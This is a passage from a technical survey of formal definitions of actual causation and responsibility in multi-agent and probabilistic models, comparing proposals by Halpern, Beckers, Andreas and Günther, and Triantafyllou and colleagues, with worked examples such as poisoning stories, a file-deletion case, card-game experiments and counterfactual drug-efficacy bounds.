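*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) reaches almost the same verdicts by a different method. In a nondeterministic model, an equation may list several possible values without giving their probabilities. Beckers simplifies the model by removing the influence of one variable on another and letting the affected variable take any value that the removed influence could have given it. An event is a cause if, in some permitted simplification, changing it might have changed the outcome.

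In the rock example, we remove the arrow from "Billy's rock hits" to "the bottle shatters". The bottle then certainly shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and may or may not shatter otherwise. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. We can't remove the direct arrow from Suzy's hit to the bottle by itself, because her hit would still influence the bottle by blocking Billy's. Every permitted simplification cuts Billy's throw off from the bottle, so his throw isn't a cause. In the deletion case, we remove the arrow from Worker 2's deletion to the loss. If Worker 1 had refused, the loss might not have happened, so Worker 1's deletion is a cause.

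The two Beckers definitions disagree about a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model has a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, the older definition counts her failure to throw as a cause of the shattering, but the newer one doesn't. Beckers also justifies the newer definition differently, by the role that causal statements play in learning and communicating how a system works, and uses stories only as a check.

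### Factual difference-making

In 2025 the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed a definition that avoids asking what would have happened without the cause. We begin with a partial description of events that includes as many of the actual facts as possible without settling whether the suspected cause or the outcome occurred. We then add the cause and see whether the outcome follows. For the forest fire, we leave both the lightning and the match open and add the lightning. The fire follows, so the lightning is a cause by itself.

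The definition also requires that any fact we leave out, other than those upstream or downstream of the suspected cause, be more deviant than its opposite. Events usually count as more deviant than non-events, and a breach of a moral norm is deviant. This condition rules out the bodyguard as a cause, because to leave the victim's survival open we have to leave out the fact that the assassin used no poison, and refraining from poisoning someone isn't deviant.

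*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, June 2026) criticized this definition, the latest of seven that Andreas and Günther have proposed. Beckers proved that it is equivalent both to one of their earlier definitions, which they had presented as a rival, regularity-based type of theory, and to a version that explicitly supposes the cause absent. Andreas and Günther therefore can't use its verdicts to argue for factual over counterfactual difference-making, because a counterfactual definition gives the same verdicts.

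Beckers also objects to the deviance condition with a variation on the trainee assassin. A trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands by to operate if the trainee loses their nerve. The equations match those of the assassin story, so the trainee should again be the cause. But morality requires the supervisor to be ready to operate, so we can't leave that readiness out as deviant, and under the definition the trainee did not save the patient.

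In the deletion case, the verdict of Andreas and Günther's definition also depends on whether the model includes the Planner. If it does, Worker 1 is a cause. We can record that Worker 2 deleted nothing and still leave Worker 1's action open, because there might have been no order. If we drop the Planner and take the order for granted, Worker 2's inaction implies that Worker 1 had already deleted the files. If we leave out Worker 2's inaction as well, the loss is certain, because one worker or the other will delete the files. No partial description leaves open both whether Worker 1 deleted the files and whether they were lost, so Worker 1 is no longer a cause. The 2015 version makes Worker 1 a cause in both models.

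### Causes without causal models

Halpern and Pass extend the 2015 version to any theory that specifies what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, $A$ is a cause of $B$ if both are true and there is some other truth $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. This covers causes that structural models can't easily express, such as someone's belief that a vaccine works. But the choice of $C$ must be restricted, because if $C$ could be "$A$ happened or $B$ didn't", every event that occurred would be a cause of every other.

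With suitable limits, the definition agrees with the 2015 version on ordinary causal models. A narrower choice of $C$ gives a different answer in some cases where an agent had many options. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. Under the narrower definition, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, so his running is a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't. For a one-digit code, Halpern and Pass find the 2015 version's answer more reasonable.

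The generalization also allows the past to differ. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't throw either. Then the bottle survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. We include the context in $C$ to rule this out.

### Logics of action

Other researchers analyse a history of actions in the situation calculus, a logic that describes what each action requires and what it changes. Liu and Belle look for the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. The outcome must hold from the end of that stretch onwards, and it must not occur if we delete the stretch and any later actions that the deletion makes impossible.

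This approach handles backups poorly, as Liu and Belle acknowledge. If a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome is that it holds at least one of them, the approach counts both actions together as the cause. The first action had already achieved the outcome, but it doesn't count as the cause by itself because the second would have achieved the outcome without it.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, allow for effects that build up over time. In their example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5 and the temperature rises by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at second 15 and the rate increases to 100. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, and the core passes 1,000 degrees two seconds later. The measurement was the last action before the threshold, but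 it did not affect the temperature. Khan and colleagues instead find the conditions driving the temperature when it crossed the threshold and the action that brought them about, which was the failure of the cooling system. They check the result with a modified but-for test that replaces the cause and any preempted actions in the history with actions that do nothing.

Both approaches easily implicate Worker 1, but for a questionable reason. The history contains an order and one deletion, and once we remove the deletion, nothing left in the history destroys the files. Neither approach considers that Worker 2 was ready to act, because a fixed history doesn't include what agents would have done if events had gone differently.

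### A version designed for large models

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much computation the search takes. In its example, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else, including Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, since a man with her score would have failed the check, and the bank would have rejected a woman with a good score without checking it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice didn't fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the cause.

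The 2015 version requires that freezing some set of variables reveal such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues score each suspected cause by sampling many sets and averaging the results. They proved that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In tests that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores matched the expected verdicts on all ten checks, and the method also worked on models too large for an exhaustive search.

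The method doesn't reduce the worst-case amount of computation, because random sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. The user must also choose how much weight each set gets. Urbaniak and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a score can then reflect how unlikely the route from an act to its outcome was. For example, someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump seems more responsible for a fire than someone whose match, dropped far away, ignites a squirrel that runs to the pump.

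### What the disagreement turns on

The table applies four of the definitions to the same cases. The two Halpern–Pearl columns leave out normality, while Andreas and Günther's definition includes its deviance condition.

| Suspected cause | Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern, 2015 | Beckers, 2025 | Andreas and Günther, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, when either lightning or a match is enough | cause | part of a cause | cause | cause |
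| Suzy's throw, with the "hits" variables | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| The antidote, when there was no poison | cause | part of a cause | cause | not a cause |
| The engineer's flip, with a variable for each track | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Worker 1's deletion | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Worker 1's deletion, with the Planner left out | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |

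The definitions agree about Suzy and about Worker 1 in the full model. They disagree mainly where two stories have the same equations but people judge them differently. The antidote and lightning stories have the same equations. So do Worker 1's deletion and the engineer's flip once we leave out the Planner, since each event opens one route to the outcome and closes the other. To count the lightning as a cause but not the antidote, or Worker 1 but not the engineer, we need something the equations don't contain, such as a ranking of what is normal or a richer model.

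They also disagree about what would settle the matter. Halpern, Andreas and Günther give considerable weight to intuitive verdicts, while Beckers points out that Andreas and Günther have changed their account of what separates preemption from a switch. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several. An investigator who has to choose one can at least check whether the verdict depends on the choice. In the deletion case, the Planner's order is a cause under every definition in the table, but the verdict on Worker 1 can depend on whether the model includes the Planner.

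## Actual causes when agents react to what they see

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Worker 1's deletion is a cause only because we can hold Worker 2's inaction fixed, even though Worker 2 would have acted differently on finding the files. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who turned the Dec-POMDP into a causal model, argue that a definition of actual cause should take account of how agents react to one another. They use two stories about poisoning, one that is a problem for the but-for test and one that is a problem for Halpern's definition.

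### The assassin with two chances

A victim is about to have dinner. At step 1 and again at step 2, an assassin can either poison the victim's water or leave it alone. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. In the actual run, the assassin poisons the water at step 1 and leaves it alone at step 2, and the victim dies.

If we change only the action at step 1, the assassin finds clean water at step 2 and poisons it then. To save the victim we have to intervene at both steps, so the but-for cause is the pair "poisons at step 1, does not poison at step 2". Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Leaving the water alone at step 2 did no harm. It is in the pair only because we have to block the poisoning that the assassin would have carried out on seeing clean water.

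They therefore propose a requirement called *counterfactual eligibility*. An action can belong to a cause only if its agent's information state at that step is the same in the counterfactual world as in the actual run. At step 1 the assassin has the same information in both worlds, so the first poisoning is eligible. At step 2 the assassin sees poisoned water in one world and clean water in the other, so leaving the water alone is not eligible, though it can still be part of the contingency.

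Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same answer here, because we can hold the inaction at step 2 fixed and change the action at step 1. But the definition doesn't include what agents know, so it doesn't guarantee this result in other cases.

### The bodyguard and the two drinks

This time the victim has water and wine. A bodyguard suspects an attack and puts an antidote into one of the drinks. An assassin then poisons one of them. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The assassin sees where the antidote goes and always poisons the other drink. In the actual run, the bodyguard puts the antidote into the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

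Poisoning the wine is a but-for cause of the death, since the victim would have survived if the assassin had poisoned the water. The bodyguard's choice isn't a but-for cause, because if the antidote had gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died.

Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's action and the assassin's action are both causes of the death. The bodyguard's action counts because the victim survives if we freeze the assassin's action at "poisons the wine" and move the antidote to the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died. They trace the problem to Halpern's minimality condition, which applies to the cause but not to the variables we freeze. The bodyguard's action meets the condition because it is a single action and can't be made smaller. But changing it saves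 the victim only if we also freeze the assassin's action, and changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Their second requirement, *actual cause–witness minimality*, applies to the cause and the contingency together. A combination of actions doesn't count if some of them would already be enough to form a cause with its contingency, and this requirement excludes the bodyguard.

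Normality doesn't solve this problem. An assassin who wants to kill and can see the antidote would not normally poison a drink that contains it, so we might rank any world with both poison and antidote in the drink as abnormal. This ranking rules out the bodyguard as a cause, but it also rules out the assassin, because the test for the assassin's action also puts both in the drink. The death then has no cause under any of the three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

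### The definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues define an actual cause by starting from a but-for cause and dividing its actions into two groups. A set of actions $A = a$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ under the contingency $W = w'$ if three conditions hold.

1. The actions in $A$ and $W$ together form a but-for cause, which has to be minimal as before, and there are alternatives $a'$ such that $$(M, u) \models [A \leftarrow a', W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi.$$
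2. For every action in $A$, the agent's information state at that step is the same in this counterfactual world as in the actual run.
3. For every action in $W$, the agent's information state at that step is different in the two worlds.

Only actions can appear in $A$ or $W$. States and observations follow from the equations, and we can't freeze them. But $w'$ may contain actions that the agents never took, which Halpern's 2015 version forbids.

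The earliest action in the combined set always belongs to the cause, because nothing before it has changed. Each but-for cause, together with a choice of alternative actions that prevents the outcome, therefore gives exactly one cause and one contingency. So the definition only divides each set of actions that the but-for test identifies into a cause and a contingency, and adds no new sets.

In the deletion case, the Planner's order is a but-for cause by itself, with an empty contingency, because the Planner's information state at step 1 is the same whether or not it sends the order.

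Worker 1's deletion and Worker 2's inaction form the other but-for cause. Worker 1 has an order in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, so its information state is the same and its deletion belongs to the cause. Worker 2 also has an order in both worlds, but the files are gone in the actual world and present in the counterfactual one, so its information state differs and its inaction belongs to the contingency. Worker 1's deletion is therefore a cause of the loss, supposing that Worker 2 does nothing.

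Halpern's definition gives the same causes, but the information states explain why the two workers differ. Worker 1 acted on facts that stay the same in the counterfactual, while Worker 2 did nothing only because of what Worker 1 had done.

The definition gives a worse answer if Worker 2 doesn't look. Suppose Worker 2 sends a delete command at step 3 whatever has happened, and the command does nothing because the files are already gone. We still have to stop both workers to prevent the loss, but now both have the same information in the two worlds, so Worker 1's deletion and Worker 2's useless command form a joint cause. Wright and Puppe used a similar case, a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, to object to testing causes in groups. Halpern's definition can single out Worker 1 if we add a variable for whether Worker 2's command removed any files and freeze it at 0. The Dec-POMDP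 definition can't use that variable because it isn't an action. For the same reason, the Dec-POMDP definition makes Suzy's and Billy's throws a joint cause of the broken bottle, unless Billy watches the bottle and throws only if it is still standing.

### Is the bodyguard really not a cause?

The bodyguard's choice determined which drink the assassin poisoned, but not whether the victim died. It is much like the engineer's flip, which sends a train down one track or the other to the same station. According to Beckers, the majority view is that such switches are not causes, although philosophers disagree about how to model them. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes how a definition can count the switch as a cause if we insist that the other track stays unused even after the switch is changed, because then the train doesn't arrive. The bodyguard's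 choice becomes a cause in the same way if we consider a world where the assassin sees the antidote in the wine and poisons the wine anyway.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the definition relies on an equally unrealistic world to make Worker 1's deletion a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this. Halpern's principle is that only what happened in the actual situation should matter, and they extend it to the information on which agents acted. But they apply this stricter test only to causes. If they applied it to contingencies too, there would be no cause of death under Halpern's definition in the story of the assassin with two chances.

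The minimality requirement therefore excludes the bodyguard, because the assassin could have saved the victim by acting differently, whatever the bodyguard did. Worker 2 could not have prevented the loss, because the files were gone before it acted.

This requirement doesn't help with Hitchcock's version of the story, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already in it. Triantafyllou and colleagues open their paper with this case to show that Halpern's definition can give a counterintuitive verdict. The victim survives if we remove only the antidote, because the assassin then adds no poison, and also if we remove only the poison. The victim dies only if we remove the antidote and keep the poison, so the two actions are a minimal set. The bodyguard has the same information in both worlds, but the assassin does not. The new definition therefore gives the same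 verdict they found counterintuitive, that the antidote is a cause of the survival, with the poisoning as its contingency.

This is hard to avoid, because the equations are the same as those for the assassin with two chances, except for their labels. In both stories, an early action is enough for the outcome, and without it a later agent would have brought about the same outcome another way. If the first poisoning caused the death, then the antidote caused the survival, unless something other than the equations and information states distinguishes the two cases.

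Normality could do so, and the definition can be extended to include it. But it could also remove the first poisoning as a cause of the death, just as it could remove Worker 1's deletion and Suzy's throw. *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) suggests a different remedy for Hitchcock's story. It lets us freeze only control-flow variables, which record the path a program took, and not the data passed along that path. This works only if the modeller can make the control flow explicit.

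The verdict on the bodyguard also depends on the available actions. The bodyguard had no control only because the model includes just two options. If the bodyguard could have put antidote into both drinks, doing so would have saved the victim whatever the assassin did. Putting it only into the water would then be a but-for cause of the death, and a cause under the new definition as well.

### What an investigator has to know

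Suppose investigators know only that the bodyguard put the antidote in the water and the assassin poisoned the wine. If the assassin had planned to poison the wine regardless of what the bodyguard did, putting the antidote in the wine instead would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice was a but-for cause. If the assassin was watching and would have responded by poisoning the water, that choice was not a cause under the new definition. The recorded actions are the same in both cases, which differ only in the assassin's policy.

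Worker 1's deletion is a cause whether or not Worker 2 would have obeyed the order. If Worker 2 would have ignored the order, the deletion is a cause by itself, and if Worker 2 would have obeyed, the deletion is a cause with Worker 2's inaction as the contingency. The size of the contingency can affect Worker 1's degree of responsibility.

If Worker 2's choices are partly random, even its policy doesn't determine what it would have done on this occasion. We can't find that out from the log either, because Worker 2 never had files to delete.

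Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the policies and the context are both known, and write that lifting these assumptions is critical for practical use. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for analyzing runs of language-model agents, does not require the context to be known. It resamples one step from the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This shows how much the step affects the probability of failure, but not what would have happened under the chance events of the original run.

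The investigator must also decide what belongs in an information state. Suppose the Worker 2 that sends its command without looking now receives a log entry about Worker 1's action and ignores it. If the information state includes the entry, changing Worker 1's action changes Worker 2's information state. Worker 2's command then moves from the cause to the contingency, although Worker 2 would have done the same thing in both worlds. This problem could be common with language-model agents, whose input often includes a transcript of everything said so far. Almost any earlier change would alter the transcript, so later agents could rarely be part of a joint cause. The investigator can avoid this by leaving out details that don't affect the agent's choices, but identifying them requires experiments on the agent.

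### How often the definitions differ in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel to find out whether the two requirements matter outside invented stories. Two agents play against two opponents. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to $N$, and a shuffled deck holds prizes with the same numbers. In each round, the top prize is turned up and all four players reveal a card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the prize, and nobody wins it if the totals are equal. After $N$ rounds, the team with more points wins.

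A player's information state consists of its remaining cards, the current prize and whether its team is ahead. One agent tries to play the card that matches the prize. The other plays its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest for the rest. The opponents choose partly at random. The outcome to explain is that the agents lost or drew. The search for causes covered every combination of alternative actions in which the cause and contingency together had at most four actions.

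In a five-card example, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and every player matched every prize, so all five rounds were tied and the game ended 0–0. Even this simple game has 19 cause–witness pairs under the new definition, each a minimal change that would have won the game for the agents. Halpern's definition gives 13.

The first agent's opening 5 is a cause by itself, because the agents would have won by one point if it had opened with a 1 or a 2. The second agent's opening 5 needs a contingency to count as a cause. Had it opened with a 1, it would still have held the 5 and would have played it in the second round. If we make it play a 4 in that round instead, the agents win by one point. Under the but-for test, the 4 is part of the cause, even though the agent actually played it in that round. Under the new definition, the 4 is part of the contingency, because the agent would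 have been choosing from a different hand. If we make it play a 3 instead, the agents win by three points. The new definition allows that contingency too, but Halpern's doesn't, because the agent didn't actually play a 3 in that round.

The main experiment used games with 4 to 8 cards and 50 runs for each size. With six cards, the agents take a total of 12 actions. In at least half of these runs, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes when counterfactual eligibility would have counted them as parts of contingencies. The but-for test did this for at least three. In most six-card runs, Halpern's definition also violated the minimality requirement at least four times. These runs usually had at least 13 causes. But-for causes always meet this requirement because they are minimal and have no contingencies.

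Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried a stricter version of Halpern's definition that rejects unnecessarily large contingencies. It violated the minimality requirement much less often, but still did so in some cases. A contingency can be as small as possible for a given cause and still contain an action that would have been enough without that cause, as in the bodyguard case.

Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112%, depending on the formula. These figures add the changes for both agents, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, in the run that changed most, so they show the worst case, not the typical one. The effect also varied widely between formulas. Correcting for minimality changed the degrees under the oldest formula, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, in only one of the 250 runs, but that formula was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual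 eligibility.

The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal even in a small game with simple players. It can't show that the new definition is better, because it counts any violation of the two requirements as an error, and the argument for those requirements depends on the poisoning stories.

### Searching without trying everything

An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical here, as it does for the Halpern–Pearl definitions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) develops a faster method based on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs. It explores a tree of choices by concentrating on the branches that have scored well so far while still trying less-explored ones.

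Each path through their tree builds up a set of interventions. The search picks a time step, then an agent, then an action different from the one the agent would have taken given the interventions so far. It then either stops and tests the set or adds an intervention at a later step.

In the deletion case, the search might begin by making Worker 1 refuse at step 2. If it changes nothing else, Worker 2 deletes the files and the loss remains. If it also makes Worker 2 do nothing at step 3, it prevents the loss. The search records this pair of changes and compares information states to separate the cause from the contingency. On another path, the search stops the Planner from sending the order, which prevents the loss by itself. The search can then discard every larger set that includes the Planner's action, which saves much of the work.

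To choose between branches, the search uses the standard formula

$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}},$$

where $Q(v)$ is the total score that branch $v$ has earned, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $C$ controls how much the search explores. The first term favours branches with a high average score and the second favours branches with few visits. In the experiments, half of the score came from how responsible the set would make one of the agents, with the agents taking turns. The other half was a hint specific to the game, such as how close the losing team came to winning. If a set later turns out not to be minimal, the search removes its score from the tree so that it no longer attracts attention.

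Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on team Goofspiel and two trick-taking games, Euchre and Spades. For each game size they used 50 runs that the agents failed to win and repeated each search ten times. When the context was known, the method almost always found the exact degrees of responsibility. In ten-card Euchre it needed at most 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of one run could take more than 10 billion. In ten-card Spades the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. Part of the gain comes from the method's tree, since even an exhaustive search reached the right answer sooner on it than on an ordinary game tree.

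For the largest games, nobody could compute the exact answer, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic planted mistakes by changing each agent's policy at five randomly chosen points. They kept the runs in which this turned a win into a loss. Searching only the planted mistakes gave a minimum degree of responsibility for each agent. In 13-card Goofspiel, the method reached these minimums in 96% of searches. Reaching a minimum doesn't prove that the search found every relevant cause.

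An investigator who stops the search early faces a similar uncertainty, because a smaller set that the search hasn't tried might also prevent the outcome. More computation can't make up for missing information. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic estimated the context from the run instead of assuming it, many results remained inexact even with enough search to solve most of the sampled contexts.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) addresses the same problem for Halpern's 2015 definition in causal models generally. Its most effective algorithm works backwards from the outcome. It looks for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then replaces those with the variables that affect them, and continues until none remain. In a test on a model of a computer break-in by ten attackers, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds.

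The algorithm needs a list of which variables directly affect which others, and leaving out a real connection does more harm than including a false one. Reyd and colleagues tested this on 300 small random models. The algorithm still found every cause when they added false connections, although it took longer. When they removed up to one real connection per variable, it found the exact set of causes in only 40% of the models. This suggests that an investigator who isn't sure whether one agent in a group could see another's output should include the connection.

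## What would have happened when chance played a part

Investigators usually see a run but not its context, so they have to estimate what the chance events were before they can test an action.

The standard method, which comes from Pearl, has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what occurred, keeping only the values of the random variables that could have produced the run.
2. Replace the action with the alternative.
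3. Run the model forward with the inferred noise.

Several values of the noise usually fit the run, so investigators repeat this with many samples and report how often the outcome changes. That frequency depends on how the equations connect the noise to the outcomes, which the probabilities alone do not determine.

### One failed treatment, three answers

Suppose a clinician gives a patient drug A, which cures 20% of people with the illness, and it fails. Drug B cures 60%. The chance that B would have cured this patient depends on how the two drugs' successes are related. The table shows three possibilities for 100 patients.

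| How the drugs work | Both cure | Only A cures | Only B cures | Neither cures | Chance that B would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients differ only in severity | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| The drugs succeed independently | 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 48/80 = 0.6 |
| The drugs work on different strains | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60/80 = 0.75 |

In every row, A cures 20 of the 100 patients and B cures 60. Since A failed, our patient is one of the other 80, and we need the share of those 80 whom B would cure. If patients differ only in severity, A's failure lowers the chance that B would have worked, because it rules out the mildest cases. If the drugs work on different strains, it raises that chance.

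If both drugs would cure a fraction $b$ of all patients, the chance that B would have worked is $(0.6 - b)/0.8$. Since $b$ can't be below 0 or above 0.2, the chance must lie between 0.5 and 0.75.

A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range. Giving A to a million patients and B to another million would confirm the two cure rates, but it wouldn't show how many of the patients cured by A would also have been cured by B, because nobody receives both under the same conditions. Evidence about how the drugs work, such as a test for the strain, could help.

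The difference matters to the clinician. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that establishing fault in medical malpractice requires showing that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach of the standard of care. If the test is whether B would more likely than not have cured the patient, the accusation fails when the probability is 0.5 and succeeds when it is 0.6. An expert who quotes B's general cure rate of 0.6 as the probability for this patient assumes independence, perhaps without noticing.

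Sometimes the probabilities are enough to answer the question. In the deletion case, suppose that Worker 2 deletes any files it finds with probability 0.7. In the actual run it found no files and did nothing, as it always does when there are none. We therefore can't infer anything about its noise from its inaction, and every model gives a 0.7 chance that it would have deleted the files if Worker 1 had refused. So there is a 0.3 chance that Worker 1's deletion was a but-for cause by itself.

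### Counterfactual stability and Gumbel-max models

With more than two outcomes, a model can fit all the probabilities and still give strange answers. Oberst and Sontag use an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

We can generate these outcomes by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, and drawing a random number $U$ to pick one. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then $U$ was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 4.

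The first answer is odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. To rule out such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative could have produced a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ is a probability under the action taken and $p'$ is the probability under the alternative. In other words, the alternative must favour $j$ more than it favours $i$. The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result could have stayed at 2 or changed to 4.

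A *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. It draws an independent random number $g_j$ for each outcome from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and selects the outcome with the largest value of $\log p_j + g_j$. This reproduces the required probabilities exactly. To infer the noise, we can draw many sets of numbers and keep only those that produce the observed outcome. We then hold these numbers fixed and substitute the new probabilities. Another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome. In the example, the model gives a chance of about 0.77 that outcome 2 would still have occurred and about 0.23 that outcome 4 would have replaced it.

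For the two drugs, the Gumbel-max model gives 0.5. Oberst and Sontag proved that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, which here means that every patient cured by the generally worse drug would also be cured by the better one, as in the first row of the drug table. If the drugs work on different strains, monotonicity is false and the model's answer is too low.

Data can't distinguish a Gumbel-max model from any other model with the same probabilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-max models in their card-game experiment and warned that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causation. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) report in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that Haugh and Singal showed that stability sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude, and argued that its use needs support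 from knowledge of the application.

A good model of the noise can't make up for a missing variable either. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on their records, after hiding the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The new policy was in fact worse than the one that had produced the records. For one of these patients, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

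### Noise monotonicity

Triantafyllou and colleagues use a different assumption, *noise monotonicity*. We put a variable's possible values in order and let its noise be a single number. As that number rises, the variable may move forward in the order but never back, whatever the earlier states and actions were. Once we choose the order, the probabilities determine every counterfactual. For two actions $a$ and $a'$, the probability that $a$ would lead to $x$ and $a'$ would lead to $x'$ is

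$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min[P(X \le x \mid a),\, P(X \le x' \mid a')] - \max[P(X < x \mid a),\, P(X < x' \mid a')]\bigr).$$

This is the length of the overlap between two stretches of the interval from 0 to 1, one for $x$ under $a$ and one for $x'$ under $a'$. If we put "cured" before "not cured", A's failure occupies the stretch from 0.2 to 1 and B's success occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.6. They overlap by 0.4, and dividing that by 0.8, the probability that A fails, gives 0.5 again.

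Any multi-agent Markov decision process has a noise-monotonic model with the same probabilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that assuming noise monotonicity restricts only the counterfactuals, so observing more runs can't refute the assumption. They used it in a simulated sepsis case to estimate an 82% chance that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI system's recommendation at step 10. The estimate depends on the chosen order as well as the medical probabilities.

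The order of the actions can change the answer a lot. Suppose that when Worker 2 finds the files gone, it reports an error half the time and does nothing half the time, and that in the actual run it did nothing. If the files are there, it still deletes them with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. With the order "nothing, report, delete", its inaction means that $U$ was below 0.5. It would have deleted the files only if $U$ was above 0.3, so the chance that it would have deleted them is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. With the order "delete, nothing, report", its inaction again means that $U$ was below 0.5, but it would have deleted the files whenever $U$ was below 0.7, so the chance is 1. A Gumbel-max model gives a chance of about 0.54.

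Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how using the wrong order affects estimates in a simulation called Graph. Six agents cross a small network by moving up, down or straight, and they succeed if they finish evenly spread over three end points. The simulation was noise-monotonic in the order "up, down, straight", so the researchers could compare their estimates with the correct answers. From 500 failed runs, they took 854 alternative actions that each had at least a 0.75 chance of turning the failure into a success, and estimated how much of each action's effect passed through other agents.

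A wrong order could significantly reduce accuracy, but the exact reverse of the correct order caused relatively little error. In theory, the reversal should cause none, because replacing $U$ with $1 - U$ turns one model into the other. The error may come from using only 100 samples for each estimate. Errors in the agents' policies mattered less. The estimates were still good enough when the assumed probability of a random move was wrong by up to 0.05 for each agent.

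In the sepsis simulator, where the true order was unknown, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar overall results. This suggests that averages over thousands of actions don't depend much on the order, but the result for the single action that someone is accused of could still depend on it.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

An investigator who can't justify any of these assumptions can report the whole range of answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for this range in processes with one agent. In principle, we could also find the range by listing every way that chance might settle the results of all actions in all states, as the four groups of patients do in the drug table. We would then find the weights on that list that fit the known probabilities and make the counterfactual as likely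 or as unlikely as possible. With ten states and two actions, the list has $10^{20}$ entries, so the formulas save an enormous amount of computation.

If the observed event had probability $p$ and the alternative action would produce the result of interest with probability $q$, then without further assumptions the chance of that result in this run lies between

$$\max\left(0, \frac{q - (1-p)}{p}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

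For the drugs, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, so the range is 0.5 to 0.75. For the version of Worker 2 that sometimes reports an error, the range is 0.4 to 1.

Lally and colleagues usually narrow the range with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, applied to the outcome that occurred. The other, *counterfactual monotonicity*, says that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative action, and can't make an outcome that could have occurred but didn't more likely. They added it because Gumbel-max models sometimes violate it. In one small example, the alternative action has a 0.6 chance of leading to a state that was reachable but not reached, and the Gumbel-max model raises this to 0.65.

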